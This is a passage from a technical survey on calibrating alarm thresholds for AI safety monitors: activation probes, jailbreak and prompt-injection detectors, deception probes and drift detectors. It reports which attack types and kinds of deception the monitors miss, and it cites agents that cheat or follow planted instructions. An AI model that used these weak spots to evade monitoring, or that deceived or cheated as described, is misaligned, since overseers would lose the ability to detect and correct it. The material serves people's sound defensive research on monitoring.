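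When unlabelled calibration traffic is treated as benign, any misbehaving cases in it push the threshold up, as in the earlier example of evasive coding sessions. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for these wrong labels by setting the threshold at a lower-ranked calibration score, and proves that the true false-alarm rate stays within the limit with high probability.

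### How many cases the operator needs

The strictest threshold that the order-statistic rule can offer is the highest calibration score. This fails if all *n* cases fall below the unknown cut-off, which has probability (1 − *α*)ⁿ. Setting that to at most *δ* and solving for *n* gives the minimum sample:

*n* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 cases. For a 1% limit it gives 298.1, so the operator needs 299.

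| Limit on the error rate | Minimum for an average guarantee | Minimum at 95% confidence | Minimum at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Dividing the limit by ten multiplies the minimum number of harmless cases by roughly ten, while going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it by only about half. To have 95% confidence in ten domains at once, an operator can require 99.5% confidence in each, which takes 528 harmless cases per domain for a 1% limit.

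These are the smallest samples that allow any threshold, and meeting them doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect misbehaviour. With exactly 299 cases, the threshold must be the highest harmless score, so one odd but harmless transcript could raise it above the scores of most misbehaviour.

### Limits on misses

The same rules also limit misses if the operator calibrates on misbehaving cases and searches in the other direction. Given *m* labelled misbehaving cases, conformal risk control chooses the highest threshold at which (misses + 1)/(*m* + 1) does not exceed the limit. The high-confidence rule counts up from the lowest score.

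With 100 examples of misbehaviour and a 5% limit on misses, the average rule allows four calibration misses. At 95% confidence the operator can allow only one, because a true miss rate of 5% would produce at most one miss 3.7% of the time and at most two 11.8% of the time.

The minimum sample sizes are also the same, so certifying a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent examples of misbehaviour. If one session in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, finding that many means reading about three million sessions. Anthropic's auto mode was tested on 52 real dangerous actions, too few to certify a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence even if it had caught them all.

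### When no threshold can be certified

Sometimes the correct result is that no threshold meets the requirement. The simplest reason is that the sample is too small. In a test on web agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless calibration cases, but a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate at 95% confidence requires at least 29. Gao reported that the data could not support a threshold, rather than presenting a monitor that never raised an alarm as a success because it had no false alarms.

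The sample size needed depends on the guarantee. The same 23 cases would have been enough for an average guarantee at 5%, because 1/24 is about 4.2%.

An operator who limits both false alarms and misses may also find that no threshold meets both limits. More data may help by reducing the safety margins, but not if the scores of harmless and misbehaving cases overlap too much.

Other limits are impossible for reasons of arithmetic. Suppose the operator wants at most a share *α* of the outputs that pass the monitor to be bad, and a share *μ* of all outputs is bad. Kotte shows that any method then has to hold back at least

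(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of all outputs when *μ* is larger than *α*. The formula describes a perfect monitor that holds back only bad outputs, and stops as soon as the rest meet the limit. For an agent that cheats in 62.8% of its runs, the highest rate in Gray Swan's tests, a 1% limit on cheating among passed runs means flagging at least 62.4% of all runs. An operator can check this from an estimate of *μ* before calibrating anything.

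### When a stricter threshold can make the error worse

Operators may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false, since reviewers experience this directly. Raising the threshold can increase this share as well as reduce it. If five of ten alarms are false and a higher threshold removes two genuine ones, five of the remaining eight are false.

Conformal risk control can fail badly when there are many candidate thresholds and no link between their error rates. One of them may look good on the calibration data by chance, and the rule will pick it.

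*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a safer approach. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the threshold's error rate exceeds the limit. The operator calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A small enough p-value certifies the threshold, and if none is small enough, the method returns no threshold.

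Testing many thresholds now creates many chances of a mistake. The Bonferroni correction handles this by dividing *δ* by the number of candidates, which makes each test much stricter. In the example of 999 cases, correcting for 100 candidate thresholds would cut the permitted false alarms from four to one.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids that drawback. The operator orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to most lenient, then tests each one at the full *δ* and stops at the first failure. The procedure accepts a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most *δ*. If several thresholds pass, the operator may use the same data to choose the one that detects the most. The method also works with several limits at once and with monitors that have more than one threshold, such as those with a cheap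 first stage followed by an expensive second one.

Two papers from 2026 examine how much of the average guarantee holds without monotonicity. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that with *m* candidate thresholds and *n* independent cases, conformal risk control exceeds its limit by at most an amount of order √(log *m* / *n*), provided the last candidate is within the limit. They also show that the rule can't do better in general. With 100 candidates, the excess is at most 1.78 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 0.56 points for 100,000. An operator can subtract this maximum excess from the limit in advance, but with 10,000 cases that is impossible for a 1% limit, because the maximum excess is larger than the limit.

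Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, ties the excess to stability, meaning how much the error changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data. One of the applications is a classifier that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and has to limit the share of wrong answers among those it gives. The share of false alarms among all alarms has the same form. For these problems the excess is at most

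2 × max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1)

where *K* is the largest number of ranks the threshold moves when one case is left out. If the limit is 10%, the sample has 999 cases and *K* averages 3, the excess is at most 0.54 percentage points. A monitor that ranks cases well should have a small *K*, and the operator can estimate it by resampling the calibration data. The estimate replaces a guaranteed value, however, so the result is weaker than the guarantee for monotone errors.

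### A test on language-model outputs

Schirmer and colleagues compared the average rule and the high-confidence rule with a more elaborate method on two kinds of task. The first was spotting wrong solutions to math problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps, estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a low enough probability raised an alarm.

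The second task was to detect harmful exchanges in two datasets. One contained conversations in which people had tried, at Anthropic's request, to provoke a model into harmful replies, and Llama Guard scored these after each turn. The other, FineHarm, contained single exchanges, which were scored by a small model trained on FineHarm to detect harm token by token.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) presents the rival method, which keeps a running ratio instead of comparing each score with a threshold. The ratio is the probability of the scores so far in a failed sequence divided by their probability in a successful one. The method raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 when *α* is 5%. Across successful sequences, the ratio averages 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. This guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning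 it holds however long the sequence runs.

The two probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them with a separate classifier for each step. The guarantee holds exactly only if the estimates are right. A second version compensates for estimation errors by choosing the alarm level from additional successful sequences, which gives a high-confidence guarantee like that of the order-statistic rule.

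Both simple rules kept false alarms within their limits on every dataset. The e-valuators did too, except that the anytime-valid version exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. On those solutions, it also had the highest detection rate at small limits, but some of that advantage came from the extra false alarms.

Otherwise, no method was best at detection on every dataset. On mathematics, the second e-valuator and the high-confidence threshold were about equal. The second e-valuator detected the most on the provoked conversations, and the simple thresholds detected the most on FineHarm.

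The simple thresholds did raise their alarms earlier on all the datasets. Part of this may be because the paper averages delay over the failures that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches difficult failures late in the sequence will have a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

Detection fell for all four methods when the score came from Mistral's own token probabilities, so the choice of score mattered more than the choice of method. Statistical calibration sets the score that triggers the alarm, but it can't separate cases that the monitor scores alike.

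On the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the simple rules to limit misses, which e-valuators can't do. The limits held, but strict limits led to many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral.

These results are good evidence that a single threshold is a sound default when calibration and deployment data match. They are weaker evidence for very strict limits, because the comparison of scores used false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%. A single threshold also stays the same at every step. If harmless sequences tend to score higher towards the end, most false alarms will come late, and the threshold will be stricter than it needs to be at the start. Schirmer and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each step, which would require testing several thresholds jointly.

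## Testing whether a threshold carries over to a new domain

The rules for computing a threshold assume that deployment cases resemble the calibration cases, but the calibration data alone can't show whether they do. To check before launch, the operator runs a transfer test, applying the finished threshold to labelled cases from other domains and counting the errors. In one test, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate flagged 27% of harmless prompts from real users.

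### How to run the test

The operator needs harmless and misbehaving cases from each new domain, none of which played a part in training or calibration. The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the monitor, the unit that counts as one case, and the threshold.
2. Score every held-out case once.
3. For each domain, count how many harmless cases and how many misbehaving cases raise an alarm.
4. Report both rates with their counts, and check whether the false-alarm rate is further from the calibration rate than chance would explain.

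An operator who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results has calibrated on the new domain, and can no longer tell how well the old threshold carried over. When testing on AgentDojo, Gao fixed every threshold before generating the test runs, used the test set once, and kept the 25 incomplete runs in the record. Gao had also set a minimum of 40 misbehaving cases in advance. The test produced 38, and Gao reported the shortfall instead of collecting two more.

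The held-out cases must not have been used to train the monitor. In Gao's test of a probe that predicts refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the published training set. Gao repeated the test on the other 762. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the false-alarm rate was 6.4% on those requests and 8.7% on the full set, so the overlap had not made the threshold look better than it was.

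Step 4 requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate because a detector in a new domain can miss attacks or raise too many false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, includes one detector built on the small language model DistilBERT and another that uses word frequencies. On code, the DistilBERT detector's detection rate collapsed while its false-alarm rate stayed low. The word-frequency detector still caught attacks in code but raised many false alarms on legal text. A single combined score for performance under domain shift hid both failures.

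The operator should also count alarms directly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) checked 21 published configurations of a text-similarity monitor and found that the code had estimated error rates by interpolating between other thresholds. For one configuration, the published false-alarm rate was 50.0%, but direct counting gave 23 alarms in 1,500 cases, or 1.5%.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

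Both the threshold and the measured false-alarm rate come from finite samples, so some gap between the measured rate and the calibration rate is normal even when nothing has changed. Suppose the threshold is the *r*-th highest of *m* harmless calibration scores, and the operator scores *n* harmless cases from a new domain. If the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases and no scores tie, all C(*m* + *n*, *n*) ways of interleaving the two groups in one ranking are equally likely.

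For exactly *k* new cases to raise an alarm, *k* new cases and *r* − 1 calibration cases must rank above the threshold. The other *n* − *k* new cases and *m* − *r* calibration cases must rank below it. Counting the rankings that fit this description gives

P(*k* alarms) = C(*k* + *r* − 1, *k*) × C(*n* − *k* + *m* − *r*, *n* − *k*) / C(*m* + *n*, *n*)

This is a beta-binomial distribution with mean *nr*/(*m* + 1). It is wider than a binomial distribution because it includes random variation in the calibration sample as well as the test sample.

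Gao used this check on AgentDojo. For a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless calibration scores. This gave 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on the calibration distribution was at most 8.9%. Among 75 harmless test cases, the expected number of alarms was 75 × 5/101, or 3.7, but the monitor raised 14, a rate of 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more alarms would have been about 0.17%.

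A binomial calculation instead tests whether the false alarm rate in the new domain exceeds the limit. If the true rate were exactly 10%, 14 or more alarms in 75 cases would occur only 1.6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, so the rate very probably exceeds the limit, but 75 cases are too few to tell by how much. The two calculations can disagree. If a threshold gave 0.5% false alarms in calibration and gives 0.9% in a new domain, the scores have changed but the threshold still meets a 1% limit.

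For a quick check without the full formula, the standard error of the measured rate is about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*))

where *p* is the expected false-alarm rate. With 200 calibration cases, 500 test cases and a rate of 5%, it is 1.8 percentage points. Leaving out the 1/*m* term, which represents luck in the calibration sample, would give 1.0 points and make ordinary variation look like a failure.

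Small test sets cause the opposite problem, since a bad threshold can easily pass. In the earlier example, with 999 calibration cases, a 1% limit and a threshold at the fifth-highest score, suppose the operator tests the threshold on 500 harmless coding tasks. If the threshold carries over, the expected number of alarms is 2.5, and seven or more would occur about 4% of the time, so the operator might treat seven or more as a failure. If the true rate on coding were 2%, twice the limit, the threshold would fail this test about 87% of the time. With only 100 coding tasks and a cut-off of three alarms, it would fail about 32% of the time, so passing would be weak evidence that the threshold is safe to use on coding.

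These calculations also assume that cases don't come in clusters. Xiao's 192 harmless test replies came from 24 request templates, so Xiao estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. An operator who tests 20 domains at the 5% level should also expect one to fail by chance, unless they apply the Bonferroni correction.

### Four monitors under one protocol

Gao ran the same procedure on four monitors. One recognised high-stakes requests, and another predicted whether a model would refuse a request. A third predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in material it had read (the AgentDojo test). The fourth predicted whether a web agent would fail at its task. The table gives the results for the activation probes, with thresholds certified at 95% confidence.

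| What the probe predicts | Harmless calibration cases | False alarms, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit | Detection, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 2.0% | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| Refusal | 372 | 8.7% | 77.8% | 71.9% |
| Planted instructions carried out | 100 | 18.7% | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| Failed web task | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The false-alarm limits held for high-stakes requests and refusals. These tests were fairly easy, because the calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark. But the AgentDojo cases also came from a single benchmark, with the same agent and the same code. Only the user tasks differed, and that difference was apparently enough to double the false-alarm rate that Gao had certified.

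None of the probes reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both limits. The weakest result came from a second AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request and caught none of 38 misbehaving cases at the 5% limit. If those cases were independent, the true detection rate is below 7.6% with 95% confidence, so the small sample doesn't explain the poor result. At the 10% limit the probe caught four of the 38, still with no false alarms.

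An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups of tasks. AgentDojo has four such groups, one of them set in the messaging service Slack. At the 5% limit, a comparison monitor that worked from the visible text raised two false alarms in 75 cases, or 2.7%. Both were in the Slack group, where its false-alarm rate was 14.3%.

### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of calibration data can make a threshold fail. The paper tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Four detectors used the model's internal activity and one used only the text. Each was tested with four open models, for a total of 20 combinations.

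Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, 500 each from ToxicChat and WildChat. On WildChat, the false alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations.

Because chance can strongly affect a threshold set on only 200 prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues calculated an upper limit for the false alarm rate if nothing had changed, which was about 9% with 95% confidence. Most combinations exceeded this limit, even after a correction for testing so many. The small sample size didn't explain the excess, since one detector, MTK, produced fewer false alarms when they calibrated it on equally small samples from ToxicChat.

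MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless. Dolly supplied some of the harmless references, as well as harmless training examples for a linear probe in the study. Both monitors gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so calibrating on Dolly lowered the threshold. An operator should expect this when calibrating a monitor on the same kind of harmless text used to build it.

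Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated on ToxicChat. The table shows MTK's false-alarm rates on held-out ToxicChat prompts before and after recalibration, then its detection rates after recalibration. The last column gives the attack type MTK detected least often and its AUROC on that type.

| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | False alarms, ToxicChat threshold | Average detection after recalibration | Least-detected attack type |
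|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | Translated requests: 3.4% (AUROC 0.902) |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | Added suffixes: 0.2% (0.918) |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | Evolved templates: 10.8% (0.925) |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | Added suffixes: 2.6% (0.850) |

Recalibration brought false alarms close to the target but reduced detection, because the earlier rates had depended on a threshold that was too low. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. That average includes attack types that MTK hardly ever catches, even though it ranks most of those attacks above most harmless prompts. With false alarms limited to 1%, no detector based on internal activity averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve attack types.

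Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. ToxicChat and WildChat differ in many ways, but both contain messages that people typed into chatbots. This suggests that an operator without data from the new domain should at least calibrate on real traffic from a similar one.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a similar gap with probes for unsafe prompts. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then tested on XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous but aren't. On those safe prompts, the false-alarm rate was 27% for a probe trained on the model it monitored and 31% for one carried over from another model.

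Calibrating on some of XSTest's own safe prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% on the rest. Alpman and Altun point out that exchangeability makes this happen for any score, even a useless one. The evidence that the probes still worked is their detection rate at the new threshold, 86.0% for the model's own probe and 81.1% for the one transferred from another model. A competing method for transferring probes between models detected only 17.7% at the same false-alarm rate.

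The pattern also appears outside AI monitoring. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, calibrated several trained classifiers to a 1% false-alarm rate on older email collections and then tested them on newer mail, where their rates were between 20% and 23%. Choosing thresholds that gave no false alarms in validation lowered the best classifier's rate only to 8.9%. When calibration and test mail came from the same collection, all the methods stayed near 1%.

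Even new wording for familiar tasks can keep a threshold from carrying over. Xiao tested a monitor that flags an agent's reply if it closely resembles the records the agent has retrieved, because the resemblance may mean that a malicious instruction is copying itself from one agent to the next. Xiao chose a threshold that gave no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. With new request templates and record formats, it gave 15 false alarms in 192 replies from GPT-6 Luna and 69 in 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol. An earlier experiment, in which the calibration and test replies shared templates, had no false alarms.

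The default threshold caught 11 of the 19 replies that passed a planted instruction on to later agents, but Xiao's stricter threshold caught only one. Many of the harmless tasks asked the agent to quote or reuse a record, so harmless replies could look more like copying than the real attacks did.

### A ranking that carries over better than its threshold

Sometimes a monitor ranks cases almost as well in a new domain, and only the threshold is wrong. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for breaches of written rules in 20 regulatory domains, including data protection, health care and finance. They built it by taking the difference between a model's average activations on compliant texts and on violating texts. A new text's score depends on how far its activations extend in the direction of that difference.

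Researchers fitted a probe and a threshold in each domain and applied both to every other domain, which gave 380 ordered pairs. The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and no pair fell below 0.79. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain produced a median false alarm rate of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile.

Part of that spread is sampling error, because each domain had only 16 to 100 pairs of test texts. With 100 harmless texts for calibration and 100 for testing, chance alone would produce a rate of 11% or more in roughly one comparison in twenty. Rates would vary more in domains with fewer texts. But the long tail remained when Sadhu and colleagues checked a subset of 210 pairs less affected by small samples.

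The median of 7% means that the threshold carried over with little damage in a typical pair, but an operator can't tell in advance which domains will be in the tail. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to these cases. When the threshold was the midpoint between the two classes, average accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 88.0% across domains, but in the worst cases accuracy was 55.6%, not much better than chance.

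Another of their experiments may explain why the ranking carried over so well. Deleting the rule from the text, or replacing it with one from another domain, did not change the AUROC. The probe apparently responds to whether a situation sounds like a violation, whichever rule applies. Such a general signal could rank cases correctly in many domains even if the typical score of a harmless text varied with the domain's subject and vocabulary.

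The ranking can also fail to carry over to a new domain. When Sadhu and colleagues trained on general safety data and tested on regulatory compliance, or the other way round, the average AUROC was close to 0.5, which is chance level. A good ranking in several related domains is therefore no reason to expect one in an unrelated domain.

### Deception probes, where the ranking may fail too

Many deception probes have a more basic problem, which is that they rank cases poorly outside the kind of deception they were trained on. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes by showing a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. They tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers.

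The average AUROC was 0.689 with the default instructions from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). It was 0.374 on one dataset, in which models contradict facts they know when pressured. An AUROC below 0.5 means honest answers tend to score higher than deceptive ones, and changing the threshold cannot correct this ordering.

Natarajan and colleagues then tried instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, had an average AUROC of 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they picked after seeing the test results, so this figure is an upper bound rather than a prediction of performance on new data. Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine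 of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, but the general-purpose probes had not learned to use it.

The study reports only AUROC, but a simple model gives an idea of what such figures mean for an alarm. If harmless and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm limit is

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

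where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.721 corresponds to about 7% detection, 0.797 to about 12%, and 0.993 to about 87%. Real scores can do worse than this. Tehabsim and colleagues found several attack types whose detection rates fell well short of the bell-curve estimate.

One suspected cause is off-policy training data, meaning text that the monitored model didn't produce itself, such as scripted lies. A probe trained on it may learn features that are missing from the model's own lies. Researchers at Anthropic tested this by getting open models to lie in 12 settings and then fine-tuning the same models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, so using a model's own lies was not enough to make detection carry over. Larger models that were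 simply prompted to judge, without this fine-tuning, often did better.

Training on more varied data has had better results, at least for changes of style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data, but performance collapsed when the writing style changed. Probes trained on a mixture of styles had an average AUROC between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not in the training data. However, a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception, and AUROC measures only ranking, so a threshold would still need its own test.

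### From short prompts to long ones

A change in prompt length can make a monitor less reliable even if the subject stays the same. When Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini, training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much as training on short ones. They trained the probes without long prompts, chose the thresholds on short prompts, and then tested on long ones. They deliberately chose the thresholds on data that differed from the test data, so their evaluation tests whether the thresholds transfer.

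Probes that average over the whole prompt missed harmful requests in long text, while attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight than others, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues addressed both problems by using the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead of averaging over the whole prompt.

Taking the highest score can make false alarms more likely on longer prompts, as it does on longer tasks, so the test set included ordinary long traffic as well as long attacks. The new designs worked much better on long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues say that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain only partly solved.

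### Finding the cause of a failure

Gao distinguishes three reasons why a threshold may be unusable. There may be too few calibration cases to certify one, the scores of harmless and misbehaving cases may overlap too much, or the distribution of scores may have changed since calibration. An operator can usually tell these apart by fitting a new threshold to harmless cases from the new domain and checking how detection changes.

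| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few calibration cases | No threshold qualifies, or detection is good enough only without the safety margin | Collect more calibration cases |
| Overlapping scores | Detection is poor even with a threshold fitted to the new domain | Improve the monitor, add a second one, or accept more false alarms |
| Changed score distribution | The old threshold fails, but one fitted to the new domain works | Recalibrate on the new domain |

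The web-agent test's only problem was too few calibration cases, and the probe's AUROC of 0.874 made no difference. The refusal probe had two problems: too little calibration data and overlap between the scores of refusals and non-refusals. At a 10% false-alarm limit, a threshold without the safety margin detected 81.3% of refusals, enough to meet Gao's 80% requirement, but its false-alarm rate was 11.4%. More calibration data would shrink the margin and might solve that. At a 5% limit, detection was only 74.8% even without the margin, so overlap was the main problem there.

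When scores overlap, the change in detection near the threshold helps show whether moving the threshold would be enough. With MTK on Llama-2, detection of suffix attacks was 11.4% at a 5.4% false-alarm rate and 100% at 7.6%. An operator who can tolerate about two more false alarms per hundred harmless prompts can fix this by moving the threshold. On Llama-3, almost all of the same attacks went undetected. Tehabsim and colleagues describe this as a more stable failure, so the monitor itself has to change.

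Changing a monitor to catch one type of attack can weaken its detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's reference prompts with examples of suffix attacks and recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of suffix attacks fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. After any such change, the operator has to repeat the transfer test for every type of misbehaviour, including those the monitor used to catch.

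Another option is to train the monitor for the low false-alarm rates that a strict alarm allows. Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at rates up to 10%, ignoring its performance at higher rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory and used test data Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse.

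A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kramár and colleagues relied on their probe when its score was very high or very low, and passed the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison was large. This method needs two thresholds, one at each end of the uncertain range, and both have to carry over to the new domain.

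If the distribution of scores has changed, the direct remedy is to recalibrate, which requires only harmless cases from the new domain. Making the old threshold stricter is less reliable. The phishing classifiers had false alarm rates of at least 8.9% on new mail, even at thresholds that produced no false alarms in validation. The AgentDojo probe at the 10% limit probably needs more than recalibration. It caught 20 of 38 misbehaving cases while flagging 18.7% of harmless ones, so a threshold strict enough to bring false alarms under 10% would catch at most those 20.

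If a threshold fails on held-out cases from the new domain, the operator can use those cases to calibrate a new threshold. Testing the new threshold then requires fresh cases from the same domain, because the operator chose it to fit the first set.

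## Correcting a threshold with unlabelled traffic from the new domain

Recalibrating on a new domain takes labelled cases, and operators may have none when the traffic changes. But the monitor scores every new transcript from the first day, and operators can use these unlabelled transcripts to detect the change. If only the mix of inputs has changed, they can also use them to correct the threshold, by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new traffic.

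### Noticing that the scores have changed

A two-sample test compares recent scores with calibration scores and asks whether one distribution could plausibly have produced both. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

*D* = max over *s* of |*F*recent(*s*) − *F*calibration(*s*)|

Here *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. In the running example of chat and coding, 98.95% of harmless scores were at or below the threshold in calibration and 95.65% are in deployment, so *D* is at least 0.033. With 100 scores in each sample, *D* exceeds about 0.19 by chance one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.033 would be indistinguishable from chance. Counting alarms is more sensitive here, because the expected number in 500 harmless transcripts rises from about 5 in calibration to about 22 in deployment.

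The score distribution can change without changing the error rates. For example, if the threshold is 90 and every harmless score rises from about 10 to about 20, *D* is close to 1 but there are no new false alarms.

The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose 100 transcripts in a million contain misbehaviour, and all of them move from just above the threshold to just below it. Detection falls to zero, while *D* changes by at most 0.0001.

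### A shift detector on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a KS detector on four classifiers that estimate how likely a prompt is to be unsafe. These were DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, with 86 million parameters each, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion and ShieldGemma with 9 billion.

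The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Because it repeats the test after every prompt, the usual cut-off for a single test would give too many false warnings. Leong instead ran 50 streams with no shift, recorded the largest *D* in each, and set the warning level at the 97th percentile of those values.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, public jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. There were 800 runs in total, using 20 random seeds and two window sizes.

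The detector eventually gave a warning in all 800 runs. In 68 runs the warning came before the shift, and in 45 the detector also gave a warning on a matching stream with no shift (seven runs had both faults). The other 694 runs, or 86.8%, were sound detections. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives the average delay in prompts, and its last column gives the share of unshifted streams that set off a warning.

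| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Suffixes | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

No classifier is fastest on every shift, so an operator can't use the delay measured with one monitor to predict the delay with another. The false-warning rates are rough because the unshifted streams overlapped with those used to set the warning level. The column for long texts also needs careful reading because Leong's software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 cases the classifier received only the harmless text around the harmful passage.

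These delays apply to a very large, abrupt rise in prevalence, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong points out that the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss in accuracy. Real changes are usually more dilute. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the KS detector reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of the traffic was shifted. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached that rate after about 930 prompts when 4% of the traffic was shifted, which is still 400 times the prevalence of 100 in a million.

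Varied harmless traffic also causes false warnings. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the KS detector's false-warning rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the warning level on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM gave a warning on nearly every harmless stream in one run of the experiment, but its false-warning rate barely changed in a second run of the same experiment.

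The size of the reference sample can matter more than the choice of test. In an earlier version of the paper, a sequential betting test seemed better than KS at detecting weak shifts. Leong withdrew that result after finding that the betting test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. With 30% of the traffic shifted, KS detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams using 100 reference scores and in all 10 using 500.

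When Leong tested the classifiers' internal representations instead of their scores, the test detected all 120 shifted streams, with a false-warning rate that ranged from 0% to 10%. Such a test can detect changes that don't affect the scores, but it is even less informative about whether the error rates have changed.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Once operators know that the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it, provided the shift is a covariate shift. The correction uses importance weights. The weight of a case is how common its kind is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. In the running example, chat fell from 90% of the traffic to 30% and coding rose from 10% to 70%:

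weight of a chat case = 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3

weight of a coding case = 0.7 / 0.1 = 7

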